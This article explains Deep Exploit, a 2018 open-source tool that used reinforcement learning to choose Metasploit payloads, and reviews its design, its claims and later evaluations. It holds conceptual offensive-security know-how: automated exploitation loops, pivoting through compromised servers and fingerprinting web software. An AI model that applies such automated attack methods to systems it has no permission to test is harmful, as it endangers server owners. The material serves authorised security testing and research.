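# Deep Exploit: the 2018 tool that used reinforcement learning to run Metasploit

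## Penetration testing, Metasploit and the origins of Deep Exploit

Deep Exploit is an open-source program that attacks a server automatically, so that the people who run the server can find its weak points before a criminal does. Isao Takaesu, a security engineer at the Japanese company Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions, released it in 2018. The program scans a machine and works out which software is running there. A neural network then picks an attack from Metasploit, a widely used framework with a library of ready-made attacks on known flaws. Takaesu trained the network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program tried many attacks on practice servers and gradually became more likely to choose the ones that worked.

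Security engineers had automated parts of this work for years. Deep Exploit drew notice in 2018 because it learned to operate a real attack framework without anybody preparing examples for it, and because anyone could download its code. Chebbi's *Mastering Machine Learning for Penetration Testing* calls it a "great tool", and Packt's *DeepExploit*, part of a cookbook on machine learning for security, praises it more warmly. Both passages mostly repeat Takaesu's own list of features, so they are evidence of interest in the tool but of little else. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, Mazin Ahmed and Khalid Farah built a tool called Shennina for an AI contest in 2019, based on Deep Exploit's concept.

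### How a penetration test proceeds

In a penetration test, a security engineer attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Matsuura Lab (2021), a security research group at the University of Tokyo, describes these tests as very useful but expensive and dependent on good engineers. For that reason, the lab was looking into automating them with reinforcement learning.

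The engineer begins by gathering information. A server receives network traffic through numbered ports, and a program listens on each open port. The engineer wants the name and version of each program, because a flaw in one release is often absent from the next. In OpenI's *Deep Exploit*, a copy of the tool's later documentation, a scan of a single practice server finds nine services, including a mail server, a name server, a remote-desktop program and two web servers.

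Next the engineer chooses an exploit, which is code that uses a particular flaw to gain access, and a payload, which is code that runs on the target once the exploit works. If both suit the target, they usually produce a session, a working connection to the compromised machine. Post-exploitation is what the engineer does next, such as gaining higher privileges or using the machine to connect to others that are not directly reachable from the internet. The engineer then reports the weaknesses to the owner.

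Metasploit supplies ready-made attack code, but the tester still has to choose what to run. *Deep Exploit*, in which the forum user Fi8sVrs (2018) reproduced an early version of that tool's documentation, includes a Metasploit start-up screen that lists 1,699 exploits and 503 payloads, or about 855,000 pairs. Most of those pairs are impossible because each exploit accepts only certain payloads. The tester must still decide which exploit to try, which "target" setting to give it (the operating system or software version it should expect), which payload to attach, and how to fill in options such as the location of a web application on the server. An experienced tester narrows the choices using the version number and memory of what worked last time. Someone without that experience can only guess, and wrong guesses take time and may crash the server or set off its alarms.

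Metasploit also accepts instructions from other programs, as Matsuura Lab points out. Software can therefore make these choices instead of the engineer, but getting it to choose well is difficult.

### State, action and reward

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can write down the right answer for every case but it is easy to tell whether an attempt worked. The learner observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. It acts more or less at random at first, then adjusts after each attempt so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely in similar states.

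In Deep Exploit, the state is a description of the service under attack (operating system, product, version), the action is the payload the network selects, and the reward depends on whether the exploit succeeds. *Smart Security Audit*, a paper on the same idea, models the security audit as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of this loop of states, actions and rewards. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the learner doesn't need to remember earlier states.

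Neural networks more commonly learn from many examples labelled with the correct answers. For attacks, somebody would first have to work out those answers for every combination of software and version. Trial and error avoids that work but causes a great many failures, which no client would want on a working server. Takaesu therefore used several practice machines, including Metasploitable2, a server its makers deliberately filled with known flaws.

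### Takaesu's earlier tools

Takaesu was a working tester who put his experience of vulnerability assessment at about seven years in his Japanese-language white paper, *Experiment of full automatic web vulnerability scanner using Machine Learning* (2017). He gave a shortage of skilled people as his reason for automating the job, citing an official estimate that about 160,000 of the 265,000 engineers then working in information security in Japan lacked the skills they needed. He doubted that training schemes could close a gap of that size. He saw automation as the American answer and gave the example of the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which machines attacked one another's software and repaired their own.

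The white paper is about SAIVS, short for Spider Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scanner. Takaesu and his colleague Takeshi Terada developed a prototype in January 2016 and took it to the Black Hat Asia security conference that year. *SAIVS* (Takaesu and Terada, 2016) states the goal of assessing web applications "like a human security engineer". Conventional scanners miss many website flaws that appear only after a visitor has completed a series of steps, such as registering, logging in and searching for something. A person who sees "Sign in" understands that an account is necessary, goes to the registration page, creates one and comes back. To do the same, SAIVS had to recognise the type of page it was on, determine whether its last step had succeeded, and find values that a form would accept.

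The pair used Naive Bayes for the first two of these jobs. This simple statistical method sorts text into categories by multiplying the probabilities of the words on the page, treating each word as independent of the rest (the "naive" part). In their example, the page contains "Sign in", "Email" and "Password". These words have probabilities of 90, 50 and 50 per cent on login pages, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5 per cent. The same calculation gives 5 per cent for a registration page and 0.1 per cent for a search page, so SAIVS classifies the page as a login page.

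They tried reinforcement learning to choose the form values. A small neural network proposed values, and Q-learning kept a running estimate of how much each action was worth in each state. In the demonstration, SAIVS worked through Cyclone, a deliberately flawed practice site. After logging in, it found a search page that would pass an attacker's commands to the database.

By the 2017 white paper, Takaesu had replaced reinforcement learning in that role with a simpler method. According to *Project Ava*, in which the British security company NCC Group reviewed SAIVS in June 2019, the original network still performed poorly at filling in forms after 300 rounds of training. With the new method, SAIVS tried stock values on practice sites, saved the ones that worked, and used a model of word similarity to match an unfamiliar label such as "E-mail" to a familiar one such as "email".

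He reserved reinforcement learning for another task, the search for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in a visitor's browser. Many sites filter out suspicious characters, so the tester has to find a string that gets past the filter. The state was where the input reappeared in the page and which characters the site removed or altered. The action was one of 20 strings that Takaesu had written in advance. A string's estimated value rose considerably when it found the flaw, and rose slightly or fell when it failed. After about 100 rounds, the network began selecting working strings more often. He trained it beforehand on a practice application because 100 failed attempts would slow down a real assessment. Deep Exploit follows recognisably the same plan, with Metasploit's payloads in place of the 20 strings.

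NCC Group thought the result was impressive but noted that Takaesu had tested it on basic web applications. In its wider search, the company found no complete working system.

GyoiThon, the next tool, was a joint project with Masafumi Masuya and Toshitsugu Yoneyama. The three showed it at Black Hat Asia on 23 March 2018, according to the list of events in Ecosyste.ms' *GyoiThon*. It handled the information-gathering step for web servers. Some products can be identified by ordinary string matching because their names appear in the text of a page. Others leave less obvious traces. The content management system Joomla!, for instance, often sets a cookie whose name is a string of 32 letters and digits, and the Apache web server labels its files in a characteristic format. GyoiThon used Naive Bayes to identify products from combinations of such traces, then called Metasploit to attack whatever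 products it had identified.

GyoiThon attacked by trying targets and payloads one after another, without using learning. The sample run in GitHub's *Next generation penetration test tool*, an early version of its documentation, shows nine failures, with more omitted in between, before a success marked "bingo!!". Later versions gather information by default and launch exploits only if the user asks, with a warning that the exploits may put a heavy load on the server and alert the owner's security staff.

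Deep Exploit appeared about ten weeks after that March showing and drew on both GyoiThon and SAIVS. The connection to Metasploit came from GyoiThon. The identification of web software did too, though apparently it was added later. The documentation that Fi8sVrs copied describes only a port scan, while the later version in OpenI adds the analysis of web pages and illustrates it with the same Joomla! cookie used for GyoiThon. Reinforcement learning and the approach of training on practice targets first came from SAIVS.

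Deep Exploit's main addition was learning which payload to choose, whereas GyoiThon had tried each one in turn. The first release kept the exhaustive method as a separate "brute force mode" for products that the user named. Takaesu also widened the scope from web servers to the other services on a machine, added attacks from a compromised server on the internal network behind it, and shortened the training with A3C, a 2016 method in which several learners work in parallel and update one shared network.

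### Release and upkeep

The earliest dated public mention of Deep Exploit is a notice of 31 May 2018, preserved in Vulners' *Automatic Machine Learning Penetration Test Tool* (2018). A forum copy followed a day later and announced the tool for Black Hat USA. Takaesu had therefore released the code about two months before he demonstrated it.

Black Hat USA 2018 ran in Las Vegas from 4 to 9 August (Black Hat, 2018). Deep Exploit appeared in Arsenal, the hall for tool demonstrations, which is separate from the Briefings, the conference's formal talks. *BlackHat Arsenal USA 2018 ToolsWatch黑客工具库*, a repost of the line-up by the blogger ssooking, lists Deep Exploit under "Vulnerability Assessment" with Takaesu as sole presenter. *Arsenal Resources*, Black Hat's guide for presenters, gives a good idea of the setting: a station with a monitor, two stools and a sign, and about an hour and 50 minutes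 to show the tool to visitors and answer their questions. More than 90 tools had a slot that summer (Black Hat, 2018). The organisers rejected some proposals, so acceptance was some recognition, but an Arsenal demonstration does not independently test whether a tool works as its author describes.

Takaesu had a hand in two entries at the hacker convention DEF CON, held in Las Vegas the same month, and they are easy to confuse. Deep Exploit was in the AI Village, an area of the convention devoted to machine learning. The programme of the AI Village (2018) lists it as one of three exhibits among 25 entries, 21 of which are presentations. Takaesu's project page links to that programme at an address containing "accepted talks", which may be why some people thought he gave one. The other entry, GyoiThon, was at DEF CON's Demo Labs on 12 August. Pentester Land (2018), a blog for testers, describes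 finding it on the Demo Labs list and trying to install it before the convention opened.

Deep Exploit's last showing of the year was at Black Hat Europe, held in London from 3 to 6 December. It was again in Arsenal, which had demonstrations scheduled for the 5th and 6th (Black Hat, 2018). According to his presenter biography on Black Hat's site, Takaesu was still developing the tool.

It is less clear how long Takaesu kept developing Deep Exploit. The tool sits in one folder of a larger repository, which also holds SAIVS, several smaller experiments and a machine-learning course for security engineers. Ecosyste.ms' *Machine Learning and Security* dates the repository to 1 May 2017, a year before Deep Exploit came out, and its last change to 2 September 2022, but that change may have been to any of the folders. The recorded 2,025 stars (bookmarks by other users) and 666 copies are also for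 the whole repository.

At least one separate copy of Deep Exploit exists. *Deep Exploit*, a page in the software directory AlternativeTo, lists the developer as "TheDreamPort". This looks like DreamPort, a rapid prototyping centre that operates in partnership with US Cyber Command, according to C4ISRNET. Anyone can copy public code, so this is weak evidence of any cooperation with Takaesu.

In April 2025 the original repository had 46 open issues and had not changed since 2022. The later documentation still describes Deep Exploit as a beta. Takaesu had tested it with software from 2018, including version 1.8 of TensorFlow, the machine-learning library its network uses. In 2019 Google replaced TensorFlow 1 with a new version that breaks much of the older code.

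## How Deep Exploit identifies software and chooses an attack

Deep Exploit takes a server's address and produces a report on that server's weaknesses. Its only learned components are a Naive Bayes classifier, which helps identify web software, and a neural network, which chooses payloads. *Hacking Neural Networks* (2019), an introduction to neural networks for security engineers, explains that ordinary scripts do the rest and Metasploit executes the attacks.

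### From port scan to report

Deep Exploit first runs Nmap, a standard scanner that sends traffic to each port and interprets the replies. Many programs give their name and version in a short greeting, which testers call a banner. In the early version whose documentation Fi8sVrs (2018) copied, a script then uses regular expressions (patterns for matching text) to extract the operating system, port, protocol, product and version.

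The script discards a lot of detail. It shortens "OpenSSH 4.7p1 Debian 8ubuntu1 protocol 2.0" to the product "ssh" and the version "4.7p1". Linux distributors often fix a flaw without changing the main version number, so a fixed server and a vulnerable one can get the same entry. "UnrealIRCd", the name of a specific chat server, becomes "irc", which would also fit its competitors. For the remote-desktop program VNC, the script records "3.3", which is the version of the protocol, not the product. Four of the nine services in the later list that OpenI reproduces have no version. The network works from these entries, so training can't recover distinctions that the script has discarded.

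Identifying software on web ports takes more work because one web server may host several products. The later version of Deep Exploit uses handwritten rules to do this. It requests files that particular products install by default. For example, a page called wp-login.php probably means the server runs the blogging software WordPress, and a folder called CFIDE suggests ColdFusion, a platform for web applications. The program also crawls the site and compares the responses with signatures, fixed pieces of text associated with a product. In OpenI's sample response, one line contains the name of the encryption library OpenSSL, and a link to "confirm.php" shows that the site uses the programming language PHP.

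Naive Bayes deals with traces that don't include a product's name, such as the Joomla! cookie that GyoiThon also looked for. For each product, the classifier calculates

P(product | traces) ∝ P(product) × P(trace 1 | product) × P(trace 2 | product) × …

The first term on the right is how common the product was in the training examples, and each later term is how often that product leaves a given trace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of the example sites ran Joomla!, that 80 per cent of those had the cookie, and that 1 per cent of all other sites had a similar one. A site with the cookie then scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for Joomla! and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for anything else, so the probability of Joomla! is about 90 per cent. Naive Bayes treats traces as independent, so when two come from the same setting, it counts the same evidence twice, which makes its probabilities too extreme.

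This classifier needs examples labelled with the right product, so Takaesu's statement that nobody has to prepare learning data can apply only to the choice of payload. A cookie or a file label may also identify the product without revealing its version, and the choice of exploit depends heavily on the version.

Once it has a list of software, Deep Exploit attacks through Metasploit. If an attack opens a session, it uses the compromised server as a relay, a technique that testers call pivoting. For example, a company might keep a database on an internal network that refuses connections from the internet but accepts them from the company's web server. Deep Exploit can reach the database by sending its traffic through the session on the web server. It then repeats the process on the internal machines, from gathering information to looking for further machines. The documentation describes a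 fixed loop, although the trained network presumably chooses the payloads on each pass. At the end, a script writes up the vulnerabilities as a web page.

### Brute force and learned choice

The June 2018 documentation describes two ways to choose an attack. In "brute force mode", the user supplies a port and a list of product names. The program looks up every Metasploit exploit for those products and runs each one with every target setting and every compatible payload. A product with 10 exploits, two settings per exploit and 20 payloads per setting (invented figures) would take 400 attacks. But this mode needs no training, and it will eventually try unusual combinations.

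In "intelligence mode", Deep Exploit uses the scan and the trained network to choose an attack. It saves what the network has learned and applies it to new servers, so the first attack can be one that worked on similar software in training. Takaesu describes this as attacking "at pinpoint", with a minimum of one attempt. If the script misidentifies the product, however, the network will select a payload for software that isn't there.

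A stored file lists each exploit's target settings, the payloads each setting accepts, and default values for the exploit's options. Deep Exploit uses the defaults unless the user changes them. In the example that Fi8sVrs reproduces, an exploit for Joomla! assumes the site is in a folder called "joomla". If the site is in another folder, the attack may fail even though the flaw is present. A human tester would look up the right folder and try again, but the network has no action for that.

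### What the network receives and what it chooses

Deep Exploit's neural network takes a description of the target's software and outputs a payload. During training, Deep Exploit launches more than 10,000 exploits at practice servers, varying that description.

*GAIL-PT* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built for the same task and compares it with Deep Exploit. When the system attacks a real server, its network takes a state made up of five inputs: the operating system, the service, its version, the protocol and the exploit module. Because the exploit is part of the state, it has to be selected separately, and the network only chooses a payload to go with it. In one example, the state describes a Linux machine running SSH (a remote login service) and the first exploit on the list, and the network chooses payload number 53 out of 593.

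Takaesu's documentation describes the reward only as depending on success or failure. In their own system, Chen and colleagues set the reward at 100 for gaining full control of the server, 1 for a session without full control, and −1 for a failure. One complete takeover therefore earns as much as a hundred limited sessions, which gives the learner a strong incentive to choose payloads that lead to full control.

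Designing a reward is harder than it looks, according to sjcaldwell, a former penetration tester who blogs about reinforcement learning. A criminal needs only one way in, but a good tester examines the whole computer network, avoids damaging it and finishes on time, which is difficult to capture in one number. A program rewarded for every success might also break into the same machine again and again. Deep Exploit largely avoids the problem because its script makes sure that every open port gets some attention, and the neural network is used only to make the next attack work.

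### Actor, critic and parallel workers

A3C stands for Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic. The actor is the part of the network that chooses. For each possible action it produces a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

π(a | s) = e^z(a) / Σ e^z(b)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions b. The critic estimates V(s), the expected total reward from state s onwards. In the version Chen and colleagues built, the actor and critic each have three hidden layers, with 50, 100 and 200 units. The actor has one output per payload, and the critic outputs a single number.

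After each action, the learner works out the advantage, which measures how much better the result was than the critic expected:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The reward is r, the next state is s′, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the attempt ends the round, there is no next state and the middle term is zero. The actor's parameters θ then change by

θ ← θ + αA∇ log π(a | s)

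where α is the step size and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The critic changes too, so as to make A² smaller the next time. In the description given by *Deep Reinforcement Learning Boosted by External Knowledge* (2017), the actor never receives the reward itself, only the state and the critic's verdict. The critic's estimates make the updates less erratic and speed up learning, as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains.

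As an invented example, suppose a service has three possible payloads, the actor gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic's estimate V(s) is 0.1. If the actor chooses the third payload and it works, the round ends with a reward of 1, and the advantage is 1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9.

For simplicity, the update here acts directly on the three scores with a step size of 1. The score of the chosen payload rises by 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The other two fall by 0.9 times their own probabilities, which is 0.45 and 0.27. Softmax then gives new probabilities of about 0.33, 0.24 and 0.43, so a single success has made the least likely payload the most likely. Later successes produce smaller updates as the critic's estimate rises. If the first success moves that estimate halfway towards the result, to 0.55, another success would have an advantage of only 0.45.

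The learner gains less information from a failure than from a success. If the first payload had failed from the same starting probabilities, with a reward of −1, the advantage would be −1.1 and the new probabilities about 0.30, 0.44 and 0.26. The second payload would then be the most likely choice, although it hadn't been tried, because it started with a higher probability than the third. When there are hundreds of payloads and few work, a learner can spend a long time adjusting probabilities in this way before its first success.

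The scale of the reward also matters. With a reward of 100 and the same step size, one success would put nearly all the probability on the third payload, and the learner would almost never try the others again. Programmers therefore use much smaller steps.

A3C normally adds up the rewards of several steps before it falls back on the critic's estimate. Over n steps, the advantage becomes

A = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(s′) − V(s)

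where s′ is now the state after the last of those steps. This helps when an early action pays off only later.

"Asynchronous" means that the parallel workers don't wait for one another. Each worker makes its own attempts, calculates its own updates and sends them to the shared network. A single learner tends to meet a run of similar situations and can overreact to them. Parallel learners meet unrelated situations at the same time, which makes training more stable, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the method, tested it on five Atari video games and found that training was considerably faster with more workers. The method also runs on an ordinary processor, and the computer that Takaesu lists had a laptop processor, 8 gigabytes of memory and no graphics card.

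Servers are less convenient than video games for A3C training, in which each worker usually has its own copy of the environment. For an Atari game, that is just another copy of the program. The June documentation shows a demonstration with ten workers, but a training run takes the address of one practice server, so all ten apparently attack the same machine. If one worker crashes a service while another is testing it, the second records a failure that its payload didn't cause. Resetting the server after every attempt would prevent this, but it would be slow. sjcaldwell's optimistic estimate for resetting Metasploitable is two minutes, so the resets for 10,000 exploits on one machine would take about two weeks.

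### Planning or a table?

Deep Exploit uses a reinforcement learning method that can handle delayed rewards, as in Go, where a move may affect the result a hundred moves later. Its own task hardly needs such a method, because whether a payload works against a mail server seldom depends on what the program tried against the name server a minute before. In the setup that Chen and colleagues used for a single server, a round ends as soon as the learner gets a reward. If that reward follows the first attempt, there are no later rewards to count, and the advantage is just the reward minus the estimated value of the state, r − V(s).

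This is close to a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. sjcaldwell gives the example of a machine with three arms that pay out with probabilities of 0.24, 0.33 and 0.41, which the player doesn't know. A simple program picks an arm at random one pull in ten and otherwise pulls the arm with the best record so far. After a million pulls, all three of its estimates are within 0.004 of the true values. The program stores only a short table. In Deep Exploit, each combination of software and exploit is like one such machine, with payloads as the arms. A table with a row for each combination and a column for each payload would hold much the same information.

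A network could do better than a table if it applied what it had learned to software it had never encountered, since a payload that works on one release often works on the next. But the way the inputs are coded may make this harder. Chen and colleagues represent Linux by the number 0.875. If products are numbered the same way, two with similar numbers may have nothing in common, and the network has no good reason to treat them alike. Long training on a handful of practice servers may make the problem worse. *Hacking Neural Networks* notes that, in general, a neural network with more than enough parameters ends up acting almost like a look-up table if it trains on its data for far too long.

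*PentestChain* (2026), which presents a newer automated testing system, states that Deep Exploit "did not generalise beyond its training targets", but this is a single sentence in a review of earlier work and doesn't settle the matter. The newer system's design is stronger evidence, because it selects exploits from a list written by people and consults an AI model only when no rule on the list matches. Its designers considered a written table good enough for most cases, and it needed no training. Takaesu had made a similar change in SAIVS, where he replaced reinforcement learning with a record of form values that had worked.

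Planning would mean accepting a poor position now because it leads to a better one later. Chen and colleagues separately set up a task that calls for this, in a simulated network of eight machines. The state includes which machines the attacker has discovered, can reach and has taken over. Each of the 72 actions is an operation on a particular machine, such as scanning it or raising privileges on it. The reward is the value of the captured machines minus the cost of the operations. Breaking into a worthless machine can be the right move if it opens a path to a valuable one, and the term γV(s′) passes that value back to the earlier step. Deep Exploit also moves from machine to machine, but it does so by following a fixed loop instead of planning.

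In *深層強化学習によるWebアプリケーションに対するペネトレーションテストの自動化に関する研究*, a University of Tokyo master's thesis on automating penetration tests of web applications, 久野 (2022) reported finding no earlier work that combined real vulnerabilities and several real tools with a learner that moves through a sequence of states. 久野 regards such sequences as the real strength of reinforcement learning.

Deep Exploit's network is better described as learning a table that maps software versions to payloads. This is still useful, because building such a table by hand for hundreds of payloads would be tedious.

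### Why it cannot find a new flaw

The actor has one output for each payload on a fixed list. Training changes the probability of each payload but can't add new ones. If Metasploit's developers publish a new payload, the network has no output for it until somebody enlarges and retrains the network. A new exploit for a familiar product is easier to accommodate, but the network hasn't been trained on it.

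Trying more payloads doesn't uncover unknown flaws, because a payload runs only after an exploit has worked. To find an unknown flaw, a researcher might read the program's code or send it malformed input and watch for a crash. Deep Exploit's network receives a name and a version number, which is enough to look up a known flaw but not to find a new one. At best, the tool might discover that an existing exploit also works against a version nobody had listed as vulnerable.

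SAIVS tested how a website handled its input, so it could find a flaw in a site that nobody had examined before. Deep Exploit covers many more kinds of software but relies on flaws that other people have already discovered. It will miss a flaw in a company's own web application unless Metasploit happens to have an exploit that fits.

The restriction also makes the learning feasible. A human tester can type anything, and almost all of it would be useless. sjcaldwell compares Metasploit to a game engine because it reduces that enormous range to a countable set of moves and returns the result of each. Deep Exploit's network cannot adjust an exploit's code when it fails or work directly on the compromised machine, though sjcaldwell warns in the same post that testers often have to leave Metasploit's menu to do one or the other.

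## What Deep Exploit claimed and what tests show

In the copy of his documentation on OpenI, Takaesu describes Deep Exploit as a "fully automated" tool that can break into a server in as little as one attempt, needs no prepared learning data and trains "very fast". He calls it a beta and mentions the more than 10,000 training exploits and the modest computer he used. But the documentation gives no success rate, average number of attempts or training time.

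In his 2017 white paper on SAIVS, by contrast, Takaesu promised to describe the method and report the results of verification experiments.

### One attempt and full automation

"Minimum 1 attempt" describes the best case, which is the same for random guessing. In an invented example, an exploit accepts 20 payloads and five of them work. A program that picks at random will succeed on its first try one time in four. If it never repeats a payload, it will need 3.5 attempts on average. Deep Exploit's average would have to be clearly lower for the training to have been worthwhile.

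The network also controls less of the attack than Takaesu's phrase "at pinpoint" suggests. According to the thesis by 久野, which describes the program's code, the program attacks a real target by running every exploit that fits the software it has found, each with a payload chosen by the network. For the invented product that took 400 attacks by brute force, choosing one payload per setting reduces the number to 20, which could still set off plenty of alarms.

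Takaesu also told testers that the tool would become more accurate as they used it. 久野 writes that learning takes place in a separate training mode, so attacks on a client's servers may not improve the network.

The claim of full automation covers six stages: intelligence gathering, threat modelling, vulnerability analysis, exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting. *Automated Vulnerability Exploitation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper on a similar tool, lists these as the usual phases of a penetration test, along with initial talks with the client. But Takaesu's account of how the program runs has no separate step for threat modelling or vulnerability analysis, and post-exploitation consists of using the first server to attack others. "Fully automated" is fair if it means that the program can get from a scan to a report without help, but it doesn't mean that the program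 does everything a tester would at each stage.

久野 recounts an experiment that shows roughly how far Metasploit alone can get. Ovidiu Valea and colleagues wanted to train a program on Hack The Box, a website with deliberately vulnerable practice machines. They could use only 10 of its 148 retired machines because the others required logins, clicks or additional tools. Hack The Box machines are puzzles, so ordinary servers may be easier, but any program that acts only through Metasploit has the same limitation.

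### Results on Metasploitable2

In 2022, Chen and colleagues compared a modified Deep Exploit with their own system, GAIL-PT. The target was Metasploitable2, which had 23 open ports and 11 types of service that Metasploit could exploit. They tested four learners, each with 20 parallel threads, 200,000 training episodes and the same settings. An episode was one round of attacks of up to 30 steps.

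The four learners were Deep Exploit, DPPO, A3C with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), and DPPO with GAIL. DPPO is a method related to A3C that limits how far each update can move the network.

GAIL adds a network called the discriminator, which learns to distinguish pairs of states and actions in stored successful attacks from those in the learner's current attempts. The learner gets more reward when its choices resemble the stored ones. It can therefore get useful feedback from a failed attack, whereas Deep Exploit's learner receives only a signal that the attack failed.

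The stored attacks that Chen and colleagues call "expert knowledge" came from an already trained model, not a human expert. The researchers saved a pair automatically whenever the model gained full control of the server. They settled on 57,296 pairs because a trial with 70,000 took longer and brought only slightly more successes.

In these runs, Deep Exploit's original code did not converge. Its loss, the error that training is supposed to reduce, grew out of control late in training. Chen and colleagues changed the loss function and used the repaired program as their baseline. This made the comparison with their own system fairer, but their results don't describe the tool as Takaesu released it.

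The failure may not have affected Takaesu's own users. His documentation mentions about 10,000 exploits, far fewer than 200,000 episodes, so users might have stopped training before the loss grew. Chen and colleagues used TensorFlow 2.1, while Takaesu had tested with version 1.8, so somebody must have adapted the code. The network may have changed too. According to 久野, Deep Exploit has four hidden layers, the largest with 400 units, but the A3C network that Chen and colleagues describe has three, the largest with 200.

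A success meant that a learner gained full control of the server, which the paper calls a successful post-exploit. The text gives only the differences between learners, but the totals can be estimated. A3C with GAIL had 75.7 per cent more successes than the baseline, and DPPO with GAIL had 46.5 per cent more. The gap between those two was 260 successes, or 29.2 per cent of the baseline, so the baseline had about 890 successes.

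| Learner | Successes compared with baseline | Estimated total | Time to exploit the 11 service types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired Deep Exploit (A3C) | baseline | 890 | baseline |
| DPPO | +276 | 1,170 | −17.1% |
| DPPO with GAIL | +46.5% | 1,300 | −55.7% |
| A3C with GAIL | +75.7% | 1,560 | −46.1% |

If this estimate is right, the repaired Deep Exploit took full control about once in every 225 episodes. That rate is low, but it covers all of training, including the early part when the learner was mostly guessing. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the finished network succeeded, which is what a tester would want to know.

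The comparison gives GAIL an important advantage, because both GAIL learners had a store of attacks that had already worked on the same server, and the reported times cover only the training that followed. Collecting 57,296 successes at the baseline's rate would take about 64 full training runs, so the researchers presumably enlarged the store in some other way, as they did in their simulated networks by repeating examples.

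DPPO alone, with no stored attacks, had about 31 per cent more successes than the baseline. Adding GAIL brought only about another 12 per cent. GAIL helped A3C much more, but A3C with GAIL had the longest total training time of the four, roughly twice that of DPPO with GAIL. Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra time went to attacks that opened a session without gaining full control.

The researchers were promoting a rival method, so they had more reason to tune their own learners than to tune Deep Exploit. They trained each learner five times but plotted only the best three runs, and they give no range for the success counts. An advantage of 75.7 per cent is probably too large to be all luck, but its exact size means little.

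The study is also relevant to Takaesu's claim of fast learning. The rewards of all four learners levelled off at around 150,000 episodes. Even at one exploit per episode, that is 15 times the 10,000-exploit minimum in his documentation. Learning might have been faster with other settings, but a network trained on the minimum could easily be undertrained.

Chen and colleagues also write that Deep Exploit attacks Metasploitable2 better than a person using Metasploit by hand, but they report no trial with human testers.

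The closest comparison with a measured success rate is the agent in *Automated Vulnerability Exploitation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which also learns which Metasploit payload to use for a given operating system and vulnerability. Its best success rate was 96.6 per cent with one vulnerability and 73.6 per cent with four. Deep Exploit has to handle many more than four, so its success rate may be lower still, but its network and training are different. The researchers trained and tested the agent on Metasploitable, so its scores have the same weakness as the results for GAIL-PT.

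### Does the training carry over to other servers?

A network can do well on Metasploitable2 by memorising a payload for each of its services, but a tester needs it to work on servers it hasn't attacked before. Takaesu expected training on varied targets to make this possible and named three: Metasploitable2, its successor Metasploitable3, and a collection of broken web applications from the security organisation OWASP. All three are deliberately vulnerable, and together they contain a tiny share of the software versions in use.

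*PentestChain* says that Deep Exploit didn't generalise but presents no test of this. The systems it reran for comparison were PentestGPT and PentestAgent, which use language models. Its description of Deep Exploit is also slightly wrong. It says the network selects Metasploit "modules", the paper's usual word for exploits, but the network selects payloads.

The same passage gives a general reason to doubt reinforcement learning for this work: an agent trained in a simulator rarely copes with the exact banners of a live server. That doesn't apply to Deep Exploit, which trained on real servers. The statement about generalisation may still be correct, but it needs other evidence.

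PentestChain's own written list has 41 entries, each linking a port and a piece of banner text to an exploit and a payload. The text is specific, such as "vsftpd 2.3.4" for one release of a file server, rather than just "ftp". The fallback is an AI model, preferably a small one on the user's own computer, and the program rejects any suggestion that isn't a valid Metasploit module. On older practice targets, the system produced an average of 11.5 ready exploits, with confirmed sessions, in about 22 minutes.

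The map doesn't generalise either, since an entry for version 2.3.4 won't match version 2.3.5. But a person can notice a missing entry and add it in a minute, whereas fixing the same gap in Deep Exploit requires finding a server with the right version and training again.

A poster from Matsuura Lab at the University of Tokyo has a diagram of Metasploit automation based on Deep Exploit, but no results. 久野's thesis, supervised by Professor Matsuura, covers Deep Exploit as earlier work, and its experiments are with new agents.

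Those experiments are still useful because they show what can happen when a trained agent attacks real software. 久野 trained the agents in simulation, partly because a real attack can take several seconds and partly because installing enough versions of the software would be difficult. One exploit for phpMyAdmin, a program for managing databases, works on 62 of its 230 versions. An agent that has attacked only one or two versions is unlikely to learn where the vulnerable range begins and ends.

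The simulation covered 15 web applications. At each step, the agent could check an application's version, try an exploit or declare that nothing was vulnerable. The first agent succeeded about 95 per cent of the time in training. 久野 then ran it ten times in each of 16 test environments with real software, and it failed every time in nine of them.

In six of those nine, no available exploit worked and the agent should have given up, but it mostly repeated attacks until it had used its ten permitted moves. The other three had flaws that affect only a few versions and had seldom come up in training. 久野 then made every exploit equally common in training, and in simulation the success rate for one rare phpMyAdmin flaw rose from 58.6 to 99.9 per cent. But with five applications present and none vulnerable, the agent correctly gave up 9.1 per cent of the time, down from 25.2 per cent.

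Deep Exploit also chooses exploits at random in training, so it may have the same imbalance, with most of the training spent on products that have many exploits. The tool is less likely to get stuck on one attack, because a script decides which exploits to run and when to stop.

A3C has done well in other research, but that isn't evidence about Deep Exploit. In *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024), Becker, Reti and colleagues trained A3C agents in NASim, a simulator of small computer networks. The agents chose between scans, exploits and other operations on each machine, but didn't choose payloads. A3C solved all three scenarios, and the researchers concluded that it generalised well.

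The study's test of generalisation was narrow because the unseen cases contained the same machines in a different order, as if somebody had swapped their network addresses. In the plain exploitation scenario, which is closest to Deep Exploit's task, the agent had to train on 20 of the 24 possible arrangements of four machines before it could solve them all. In early trials with a single arrangement, agents memorised the attack and skipped the scan.

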